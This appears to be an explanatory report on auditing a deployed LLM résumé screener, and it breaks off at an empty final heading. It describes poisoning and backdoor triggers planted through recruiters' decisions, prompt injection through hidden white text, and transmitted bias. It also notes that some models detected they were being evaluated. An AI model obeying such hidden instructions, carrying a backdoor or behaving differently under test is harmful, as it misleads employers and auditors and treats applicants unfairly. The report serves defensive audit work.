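# Auditing deployed AI systems for data poisoning, adversarial inputs and training-data bias

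## What a post-deployment audit examines

A post-deployment audit is a structured assessment of whether the evidence at a given time supports claims about an artificial intelligence (AI) system in use. The claims may come from the company that runs the system, a law or a technical standard. One claim might be that the system scores men and women alike, or that outsiders cannot steer its decisions. The auditor checks each claim using evidence from tests, logs, documents and interviews. Audits are needed after release because an AI system learns its behaviour from data and keeps receiving new data. A system that passes every test at launch can still go wrong later because someone corrupts the data it learns from or feeds it misleading inputs, or because it has learned the biases in old records.

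### Audits, monitoring and tests before release

Writers on AI define "audit" differently. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, takes a broad definition from a recent MIT Press book, "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to a system. He adds that "evaluation" or "assurance" may be a better word when a product team examines its own product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguish verification, which confirms that a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures the characteristics of a system or organisation. An audit may involve both. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology and "assurance" for checks of technology and process combined.

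An exact statement of the claim being audited matters more than its label. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, shows why. Journalists at ProPublica argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants because its rate of false alarms differed by race. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another standard, under which a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that analyses of the same data can reach conflicting conclusions when nobody has specified the criterion.

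Monitoring is the ongoing measurement of a system in use, and it may supply evidence to an audit. The fullest survey of it comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting document, NIST AI 800-4, by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sorts monitoring into six categories:

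- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: how people and the system interact, and whether its outputs are clear and of good quality
- security: where the system is open to attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and other rules
- large-scale impacts: its wide downstream effects on people

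Data poisoning and adversarial inputs belong mostly under security. Bias has no category of its own and could fall under functionality, compliance or large-scale impacts, so a company can have a monitoring programme for each of the six categories and still have nobody responsible for bias.

One workshop participant asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and Rao and colleagues list this as an open question, along with how often to monitor. A workable answer is that monitoring produces measurements, which an auditor can use to reach a verdict. For example, a company might monitor its hiring system with a weekly chart of the share of women among the applicants the system favours. An auditor might then find that the chart, together with other evidence, does not support the company's claim of equal treatment.

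### A résumé screener, and why its test results expire

The example throughout is a hypothetical company that receives 40,000 job applications a year and uses a language model to screen the résumés. The model is open-weight, meaning that its developer published its numerical parameters for anyone to download. The company has fine-tuned the model, meaning that it trained the model further on its own examples. The model scores each résumé, recruiters decide whom to take forward, and every quarter the company retrains the model on the recruiters' decisions.

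Even if the company tested the screener thoroughly before launch, those results were limited. Rao and colleagues note that pre-release tests mostly take place in controlled settings, that the same input can produce different outputs at different times, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated. The results also become outdated after launch.

Retraining is the most obvious reason that earlier test results stop applying. Within three months the company has replaced the parameters it tested, and over a year it runs four retrained versions, each trained on roughly 10,000 more applications. Updates to the surrounding software, such as the program that extracts text from a PDF, can change the model's input even when the model stays the same. New uses also bring new errors. A screener that the company tested on applications for warehouse jobs may do worse when a manager starts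 using it to fill accounting posts.

Inputs change too, partly because applicants respond to the screening. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés for text that applicants had hidden from human readers but not from software. In the data that go back furthest, the share of résumés with such text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. A company that estimated its 2024 exposure from 2023 data would have underestimated it by a third or more.

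The screener and its users also form a feedback loop. Its scores influence recruiters' decisions, and those decisions become the next quarter's training data. Vadlamani and colleagues list such loops among the ways a deployed system can amplify bias. For reasons like these, Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding stays valid. For the screener, one obvious condition would be the model version.

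### Three ways in

**Data poisoning** is the deliberate corruption of a system's training data to change its behaviour. The standard taxonomy of such attacks is in another NIST document, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The stage is the most useful of these for planning an audit because it determines where the auditor should look. Poisoning happens during training, so the evidence lies in the data and in the trained model.

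Vassilev and colleagues regard poisoning as difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. In the cases they document, the operator had given the public that control. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016, and the company took it down in less than a day. Spammers sent Google's Gmail filter millions of emails to try to retrain it. On VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, someone submitted many near-copies of a piece of ransomware so that the service would misclassify that family. All three systems kept learning after release, as the screener does. A recruiter who takes money from a staffing agency could approve the agency's candidates for three months, and the next retraining would teach the screener to favour them.

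Crude poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and ordinary accuracy figures usually reveal it. A backdoor is harder to notice because the planted behaviour appears only in response to a trigger, which is a word, pattern or topic chosen by the attacker. In BadNets, the 2017 experiment that introduced the technique, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class the researchers had picked. The screener's trigger might be the name of a nonexistent certificate. If the corrupt recruiter approves every résumé that mentions it, the model may learn to do the same while scoring everyone else normally. A backdoor can also arrive inside the downloaded model. Vassilev and colleagues describe versions that survive when a user fine-tunes a model's last few layers on clean data.

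**Adversarial inputs** are inputs crafted to make a deployed system err or misbehave. They enter through live use and leave the model itself unchanged. For language models, the most relevant type is prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads. It works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the outside material as one stream of text. According to *ResumeShield* (2026), a candidate can steer the outcome of résumé screening if any part of their text reaches the model as an instruction rather than as material to judge. A candidate could try this by adding white text on a white page that tells the model to give a top score.

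Zhang and colleagues found hidden text of this kind in 2,030 résumés, about 1% of the total. More than 90% of those contained no instructions. They held lists of skills or invented experience, meant to match a keyword search or raise a score. The study also counts these as prompt injection, but under the narrower definition given above they are a different kind of adversarial input, and filters that look for commands will miss them. At the rates in the study's two datasets, the screener would receive roughly 370 to 480 résumés with hidden text a year, of which some 16 to 45 would contain instructions. These figures count attempts, and separate testing is needed to find out whether an attempt changes a score.

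**Transmitted bias** is a systematic difference in treatment between groups that a system acquires from its training data or from a model it was built on. It can arise without an attacker. Suppose the company's recruiters have for years passed over people with gaps in their employment, many of them mothers. The records mark those applicants as rejected, and a model trained to treat rejection as a sign of low merit will give similar applicants lower scores. The downloaded model may also have acquired biases from the text its developer trained it on. NIST's attack taxonomy does not cover transmitted bias, because Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that arise without an adversary. An audit based only on the taxonomy would miss the exposure most likely to affect ordinary applicants.

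Data poisoning and training-data bias can be hard to tell apart. If a hiring screener's scores for one group fall after retraining, the cause may be the decisions of one malicious recruiter or of forty honest recruiters who share a bias they haven't noticed. An auditor can't tell which from the scores alone, and needs access to records of who made each decision and when.

### Rates, errors and what a clean sample proves

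Most audit evidence is a rate, the number of cases in which something happened divided by the number examined. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the rate depends not only on the model but also on how the tester provoked the behaviour, how the tester scored it, the assumed attacker and the sampling, and that changing any of these changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

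A rate from a sample is also only an estimate. Suppose an auditor draws 400 of the year's applications at random and finds that the screener scored 40 of them wrongly. The estimated error rate is 10%. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95 out of 100 repeated samples. For a sample of n cases and an observed rate p that is not close to 0 or 1, a common approximation is

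p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which here gives about 7% to 13%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases.

A test for faults can raise an alarm on a clean case (a false positive) or miss a real fault (a false negative). Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose detectors of prompt injection on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. One of them, DataSentinel, caught 87 of the 100 but also flagged about 9,600 of the 9,900 clean résumés, so less than 1% of its alarms were correct. Another, PromptArmor, raised only a dozen alarms, five of them false, and missed 93 of the 100.

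Even a far better detector can raise mostly false alarms when faults are rare. One that misses 10% of altered résumés and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would catch 360 of the 400 altered résumés among the screener's 40,000 applications. It would also flag 1,980 clean ones, so about 85% of its alarms would be false. An auditor needs both error rates, and a rough idea of how common the fault is, to judge how likely an alarm is to be correct.

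What if a test finds nothing? If the true fault rate is p, the probability that n independent cases all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit of the fault rate, at 95% confidence, is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Kaur traces the result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and calculates that a tester needs 299 clean cases to support a claim that the rate is below 1%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives about 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. The formula gives the following results for the screener.

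| Cases examined, all clean | Upper limit on the fault rate | Faults a year at that limit (40,000 applications) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | about 1,180 |
| 299 | 1.0% | about 400 |
| 520 | 0.57% | about 230 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | about 40 |

In the résumé study, two purpose-built detectors agreed that 61,151 résumés were clean. Zhang and colleagues read 100 of these at random, found no hidden text, and took this as a sign that the detectors rarely miss anything. They may well be right, but finding none in 100 is compatible with hidden text in almost 3% of the cleared résumés, or about 1,800. The two detectors together had found some 720 genuine cases in that dataset. The researchers say that they cannot claim zero misses and that their prevalence of 1% is a lower bound. On this sample alone, the true prevalence could be as high as 4%.

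A clean test result is stronger evidence against common faults than against rare ones. Kaur gives the example of a test of 520 prompts. A model that fails 1% of the time would almost never complete it without a failure, so a clean result is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. But a clean result barely helps distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because models with those rates would complete the test without a failure in 59% and 77% of attempts, respectively.

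All of this assumes that the cases are independent and that they resemble the inputs the system receives in use. Five hundred rewordings of one attack are closer to one independent case than to 500. Kaur adds that passing must reflect a general property of the model, not familiarity with the test items.

Backdoors violate the second assumption almost by design. Suppose an attacker's friends put the trigger in four of the year's 40,000 applications. A random sample of 2,995 has only about a one-in-four chance of including any of them, and a reader who saw one would find an ordinary résumé with a high score. An auditor must search for the trigger directly to rule out a backdoor.

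## What laws and standards require audits to cover, and how often

None of the main AI laws in force in December 2026 requires a company to search its hiring system for a trigger. The European Union's AI Act comes closest because it names both data poisoning and adversarial inputs, but its rules for hiring systems do not apply until December 2027. New York City already requires a yearly bias audit, but its law does not mention attacks. Auditors still start with these laws because they set the minimum an audit must cover and, in some places, who may conduct it.

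### The EU AI Act: what it names

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, others because their use is listed in Annex III, which includes employment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Most duties fall on the provider, who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name. Lighter ones fall on the deployer, who uses it. The company with the résumé screener would probably be both, because it fine-tuned the model and uses it in its own hiring.

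Article 15 covers security. The official text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires providers to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks including manipulation of the training data (data poisoning), manipulation of pre-trained components (which the Act calls model poisoning) and inputs designed to make a model err. The screener is exposed to all three, since a bribed recruiter could corrupt its training data, the downloaded model could contain a backdoor, and a résumé could contain hidden text. The Act does not mention prompt injection by name, but an instruction hidden in white text is clearly an input designed to cause a mistake.

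The same article requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This duty covers the screener's feedback loop. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) adds that such loops can also cause distribution shift, where the data a system meets in use stop resembling the data it learned from. The loop can therefore make the screener less accurate as well as less fair, and an auditor has reason to examine it for both effects.

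Article 15 leaves some doubt about whether it covers insiders. The general duty is to resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, but a recruiter who takes bribes is an employee authorised to enter decisions. The later sentence on data poisoning has no such limit, so it probably covers him. A security team that reads only the general duty may test its defences against outsiders and fail to check recruiters' decisions.

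Article 15 contains no test procedure, maximum attack success rate or audit interval. It directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and it requires providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. That declared figure is the closest the article comes to an acceptance criterion, and the provider chooses it. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that instruments like this one set important expectations without specifying how an audit should work. They reviewed 74 studies and surveyed 128 practitioners to develop 44 requirements for an auditing framework, but nobody has yet tried these in real audits. A provider that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller firms.

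Under a 2026 amendment, a high-risk system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on products with digital elements, also counts as meeting those in Article 15 of the AI Act. An auditor who receives a declaration of compliance on this basis should still ask whether anyone tested the system for poisoning.

Article 10, on data, is the main provision on bias. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The data must be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system will be used. The article singles out cases where a system's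 outputs influence its future inputs. It leaves the fairness measure and any threshold to the provider. Because its wording concerns the data, a company could examine its records carefully and still not know how the trained screener treats women.

To compare groups, the company has to know which applicants belong to which group, but European data protection law restricts the use of facts such as ethnic origin. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), widened an exception to this restriction. Article 4a now lets deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do so. The company must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, limit who can see the personal data, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and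 give no other party access. Read literally, the last condition would stop the company from handing the data to an outside auditor, who might have to write the tests and have the company's staff run them. The article permits bias checks by deployers and on systems outside the high-risk class, but does not require them.

### The EU AI Act: who checks, when, and from what date

The Act relies more on monitoring than on periodic audits. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies (European Commission, *Article 72*). Providers write their own monitoring plans, in proportion to the risks, and no fixed interval applies. The Commission must give them guidance and a template by 2 September 2027. Deployers must also monitor the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*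 summary, they must keep logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents. Six months is short for the screener, because a log from January could be gone by the time an auditor arrives in December to investigate why scores changed after the spring retraining.

Before release, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include employment systems such as hiring tools, go through internal control, meaning the provider does the assessment without an outside body. Regulators can also investigate, and the EU's AI Office may appoint independent auditors for the systems it supervises. That power would not normally apply to the screener, because the AI Office supervises a system built on a general-purpose model only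 when the same company or group made both, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

A substantial modification calls for a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. It is unclear whether this exemption covers retraining that staff start by hand every quarter, because *Recital 128*, an explanatory note to the Act, describes continued learning as "automatically adapting" how a system carries out its functions. A change of purpose is a clearer case. If the company assessed the screener for warehouse jobs and later used it for accountants, the screener would need a new assessment.

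None of these requirements yet applies to hiring systems. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the July 2026 amendment, the requirements for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 and those for safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing the monitoring article, but that article has little practical effect before December 2027 because the duty is to check compliance with requirements that do not apply until then. Article 4a is already in effect, so a company that wants to test for bias now can use it.

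The amendment also kept a concession for older systems, which may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system already in use on 2 December 2027 falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) The screener would be such a system. Replacing the downloaded model with a different one looks like a significant change, while retraining the same model on another quarter's decisions may not be. The amendment does not settle which changes count. If retraining does not, the company could retrain the screener every quarter for years without Article 15 ever applying to it.

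### New York City's yearly bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 sets the clearest audit duty now in force for a hiring tool. According to the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers and employment agencies may not use an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within one year of its use. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The rule took effect on 5 July 2023, according to the department's slides for a *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023).

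The auditor must be independent, which rules out anyone who helped develop or use the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or how highly it scores them, and reports the results as impact ratios. The law does not require the audit to cover age or disability, or to test for poisoning or adversarial inputs. It also sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes a poor ratio has met its audit duty, though an applicant who sues for discrimination may use the ratio as evidence. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day. However, the State Comptroller has called the city's enforcement "ineffective".

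The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. The company could argue that the law doesn't cover its screener because recruiters read every résumé and treat the score as one factor among several. An auditor can check that argument against the records. If recruiters almost never advance candidates with low scores, the claim that they weigh the score lightly is hard to believe.

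The one-year limit also poorly suits a model that changes every three months. Suppose an independent auditor tests the screener in January, and the company retrains it in March, June, September and December. The company can keep citing the January audit throughout the year, although every applicant after March is screened by a model the auditor never tested. The company could argue that it is still the same tool, and the city's summary of the law gives no separate deadline after retraining.

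### Colorado and California

Colorado reduced its legal requirements for AI systems before they took effect. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to assess the impact of high-risk systems and take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law drops the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), and the affirmative duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

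Colorado's narrower replacement for its AI Act requires notice, recordkeeping and human review for automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, such as those on employment. These duties start on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law sets no audit interval and requires no test for bias, poisoning or adversarial inputs. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, so using a biased screening tool remains a legal risk. The required records may be more useful to an auditor than the rest of the statute because they can help trace a change in scores.

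California has two sets of rules that matter for hiring, and PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the result as increasingly complex for employers. The state's Civil Rights Council adopted employment regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, that apply existing discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep the related data for four years. The regulations do not require bias testing, but testing, or the lack of it, is relevant evidence when an applicant brings a claim. A court may consider how good and how recent the test was and how the employer responded to the results, so a test of a much earlier model would be a weak defence.

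The second set comes from the California Privacy Protection Agency, applies to larger for-profit businesses and took effect on 1 January 2026. A business must complete a risk assessment before it uses automated technology for a significant decision such as hiring. It must then review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. For uses that began before 2026, the first assessment is due by the end of 2027. From 1 January 2027, businesses must also give people notice, an explanation and, in some cases, a way to opt out.

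These privacy rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They may not cover a screener if recruiters actually review its scores and have the authority to depart from them. The business carries out its own assessment, and the rules do not require a poisoning test or a particular measure of bias. They are unusual in setting both a fixed interval and a deadline that runs from a change in the system. That deadline is 45 days, which is short enough to fall between two of the screener's quarterly retrainings.

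### Rules for frontier developers

Other laws cover companies that train the largest general-purpose models. The company with the screener is not one of them, but the developer of the model it downloaded might be. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and places similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its reporting deadline is 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the news site The Paypers.

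Neither law requires a yearly independent audit. Illinois was the first state to require one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

The only commitments at the federal level are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. The agreement carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September.

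These state laws aim chiefly at catastrophic harm, and none requires a test for poisoned training data or biased decisions. The accord's published deadlines do not include such a test either. A developer could include backdoor tests in its safety framework, and an Illinois auditor might then check whether the developer had run them. Even a thorough audit would cover the model as the developer released it, so the company would still need evidence about its own fine-tuned version.

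### Standards that let risk set the interval

ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard published in 2023, describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI systems. An organisation that adopts the standard must assess risks and impacts at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. It must also run internal audits on a schedule it sets itself. Organisations that want a certificate also need audits by an outside certification body, usually on a three-year cycle with a surveillance visit each year.

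The certificate applies to the management system. A certified company must have a process for finding and treating AI risks, and that process could lead it to test for poisoning, adversarial inputs or bias. The standard does not set a particular test or passing result for any of them. An auditor can use the company's risk register to see which exposures it considered and why it left others out, but the certificate alone is little evidence of whether the screener has a backdoor. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework is similar. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that it treats security and resilience as characteristics of trustworthy AI without specifying an audit.

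US banking supervisors have used risk-based review of models for much longer, and in 2026 they loosened it. In April, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new text as tailored to each bank's risk profile, size and complexity. The new text covers validation, testing during development, outcome monitoring and vendor products. The supervisors expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

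The guidance is not binding. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, states that failure to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. It also repeats an earlier clarification that smaller community banks need not validate their models every year. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing, and the agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of them. The guidance therefore covers a bank's conventional credit-scoring model but not a screener built on a generative language model, even if a bank runs it.

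There is a good argument for letting organisations set the audit interval according to risk. A model that a bank rebuilds every month needs more attention than one that has barely changed in five years, but a yearly rule puts both on the same schedule. However, this flexibility also lets an organisation choose a long interval to save money. An auditor working under a risk-based standard should ask for the reasoning behind the interval in writing and check it against the system's history of changes.

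### The minimum for the screener

The table compares the instruments as they stand in December 2026. "None" in the exposures column means that the instrument sets no specific duty to examine data poisoning, adversarial inputs or training-data bias.

| Instrument | Who must comply | Exposures covered | Interval or event | Who audits or assesses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, hiring systems | Providers; deployers for some duties | All three | Lifetime monitoring; new assessment after substantial modification | Provider | Main duties from 2 December 2027 |
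| NYC Local Law 144 | Employers, employment agencies | Bias by sex, race and ethnicity | Audit within one year of use | Independent auditor | In force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Businesses using covered tools | None | None | No audit required | From 1 January 2027, unless delayed |
| California employment rules | Employers | Bias, through discrimination law | None; recency counts as evidence | No audit required | In force |
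| California privacy rules | Larger businesses | None | Every three years; 45 days after material change | The business | In force, with later deadlines |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | None | Yearly framework review; incident reports in 15 days | No audit required | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | None | Incident reports in 72 hours | No yearly audit required | From 1 January 2027 |
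| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | None | Yearly audit | Independent auditor | From start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Six named companies | None | Hire auditor by 31 December 2026 | Outside auditor | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | None by set test | Planned intervals; significant changes | Internal auditor; outside certifier | Voluntary |
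| US bank model guidance | Mainly banks above $30 billion | None | Set by risk | Varies with the bank | Current, not enforceable |

The legal requirements for the screener depend on where the company recruits. If it hires in New York City and its recruiters rely heavily on the scores, it needs an independent bias audit every year. In California, it must keep its records and would be wise to test after each retraining, since a court may ask how recent the last test was. From January, it will probably have to give applicants in Colorado notice and human review. In the EU, it has a year to prepare, or longer if regulators decide that retraining leaves the design unchanged.

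In December 2026, these laws require a company only to compare selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity once a year. They don't require anyone to check the recruiters' decisions for signs of bribery, test the downloaded model for a backdoor or find out whether hidden text can raise a score. An auditor who wants those checks done needs the company to agree to them when they settle the scope.

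## Setting the scope, the access and the pass criteria

Before testing starts, the auditor and the company should agree in writing on which parts of the system the audit covers, which claims it checks, what the auditor may see and which results count as a pass. Owotogbe and colleagues advise auditors to start from a defined claim rather than from whatever test is available. To do this, the auditor lists the system's components, finds out who can change each one, ranks the exposures by likelihood and harm, and then, for each exposure, writes a claim that evidence could prove wrong.

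### Components and who can change them

The inventory should include everything that can affect a decision, including the software and people around the model. In this example, the screener takes job descriptions from a vacancy database, removes hidden text with a filter and writes its scores into the company's recruitment software. It recommends applicants who score at least 70 out of 100, and recruiters can accept or overrule the recommendation.

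| Component | Who can change it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Its developer; engineers who download it | It arrives with a backdoor or biases |
| Fine-tuning data | Recruiters, through their decisions; applicants, through their résumés; data engineers | It contains poisoned or biased examples |
| Retrieval source (vacancy database) | Hiring managers | A job description contains misleading instructions or needlessly excludes a group |
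| Tool (link to the recruitment software) | Engineers; the software's supplier | Someone alters a score after the model produces it |
| Filters (text extraction and hidden-text removal) | Engineers; suppliers | Hidden text reaches the model |
| Human reviewers | Recruiters; the managers who instruct them | They take bribes, share a bias or approve scores without reading |

The company's own list of models may be incomplete. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to obtain a full inventory of models and compare it with training logs, model repositories and deployment records. The screener's logs should show four retraining runs a year. A fifth run might be a discarded experiment or a separate, unlisted version for accounting posts.

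Components from outside suppliers are harder to check. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest using a bill of materials, which lists the models, datasets and software a system depends on. If the auditor cannot examine one of these components, they should state in the audit's conclusion how that limits the findings.

The auditor should fill in the table's middle column from account permissions and logs, because an organisation chart won't show who still has an old password. The column should also include indirect routes. Applicants cannot open the training database, but their résumés enter it once a recruiter decides on them. A staffing agency could exploit this without bribing a recruiter, by sending 50 strong candidates whose résumés all mention the same invented certificate. Honest recruiters would approve many of them, and the next retraining might teach the screener to reward the certificate.

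### Ranking the exposures

An exposure's rank determines its share of the budget. For the screener, transmitted bias probably ranks first because it can affect so many people. Suppose half of the 40,000 applicants are women, who are on average as qualified as the men, and the screener recommends 10% of the men and 8% of the women. It would then recommend 400 fewer women than men every year.

The company will almost certainly receive adversarial inputs. At the rates Zhang and colleagues measured, it would receive several hundred résumés a year with hidden text. But many of these attempts may fail, and each successful one helps a single applicant at the expense of others.

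Data poisoning is the hardest to rank because the auditor has no comparable figure for how often it happens. It is better to judge its likelihood by how much opportunity an attacker would have. At this company, one recruiter working alone can decide on hundreds of applications, and those decisions go straight into the training data. The harm could also last, because a backdoor would work for every candidate the agency sent until someone found it. That potential harm justifies a test even if the auditor thinks an attack is unlikely.

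Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily end up focusing on what is most legible instead of what carries the most risk. An auditor could write a set of résumés with hidden text in an afternoon, while checking recruiters' decisions requires records, interviews and the company's cooperation. If the audit plan consists mostly of hidden-text tests, the auditor should ask whether they chose those tests because of the risk or because they were convenient.

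### Writing claims that a test can refute

"The screener is secure" is too vague to test. In the definition Owotogbe and colleagues use, a robustness claim specifies a system or component, the acceptable behaviour it should maintain, the conditions under which it should maintain it, and the acceptance criterion. A claim about an attack also needs a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows and can do. The same format works for bias, except that there is no attacker to describe.

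Small differences in the wording of a pass criterion can change the result, so the auditor has to choose the criterion before testing. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025), a study of attacks on résumé screening, counts an attack as successful if it produces any change above zero in the measure it uses. *ResumeShield* counts only attacks that change the screening outcome. If hidden text raised an applicant's score from 40 to 45 and the screener still did not recommend them, the attack would succeed under a rule that counts any rise in score and fail under one that counts changed outcomes. Counting any rise may reveal a weakness that a better attack could exploit, while counting changed outcomes is closer to measuring the harm.

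The table gives a complete claim for each exposure, about the version of the screener that the company trained in December. The impact ratio in the last column is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

| | Data poisoning | Adversarial inputs | Transmitted bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Nobody has used the latest quarter's training data to plant a preference in the December model. | Hidden text in a résumé does not win the applicant a recommendation. | The screener recommends applicants of each sex, race and ethnicity at similar rates. |
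| Threat model | A recruiter who decides on up to 400 applications a quarter, or an agency that submits up to 50 résumés. Neither can change the code or the weights. | An applicant who can put any text in the file, knows the published techniques and has a copy of the base model, but cannot see the scores. | No attacker. The bias may come from past decisions or from the base model. |
| Evidence | The quarter's roughly 10,000 training records, with the recruiter and date for each | Résumés with and without hidden text, run through a full copy of the live system | A quarter's recommendations, with each applicant's group |
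| Acceptance criterion | The auditor's check finds all 29 sets of poisoned records that a colleague has planted in a copy of the data, and the company can explain every suspicious pattern in the real data. | None of 299 independent attacks turns a rejection into a recommendation. | Every group's impact ratio is at least 0.80. |

The numbers in the first two criteria come from the formula for clean samples. If the check caught only 90% of such attacks, it would find all 29 less than 5% of the time. Likewise, 299 failed attacks support a claim that the attack success rate is below 1%. At a rate of 1%, about four or five of the year's résumés with hidden text would still get a recommendation, and the company has to decide whether it can accept that.

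The bias criterion is a policy choice. It follows the four-fifths rule, which Vadlamani and colleagues cite as a fairness notion that regulations already specify. A screener that recommended 10% of men and 8% of women would pass with a ratio of exactly 0.80, despite the yearly gap of 400 women. A company that finds this unacceptable should set a higher ratio before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick one that the screener meets.

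The poisoning claim does not cover a backdoor in the downloaded model, because recruiters' decisions contain no evidence about what the model's developer did. A backdoor needs a separate claim that names the developer, or someone who tampered with the download, as the attacker. The test résumés have to stay out of the next quarter's training data, or the audit itself could poison the screener.

### The 2026 study of audit requirements

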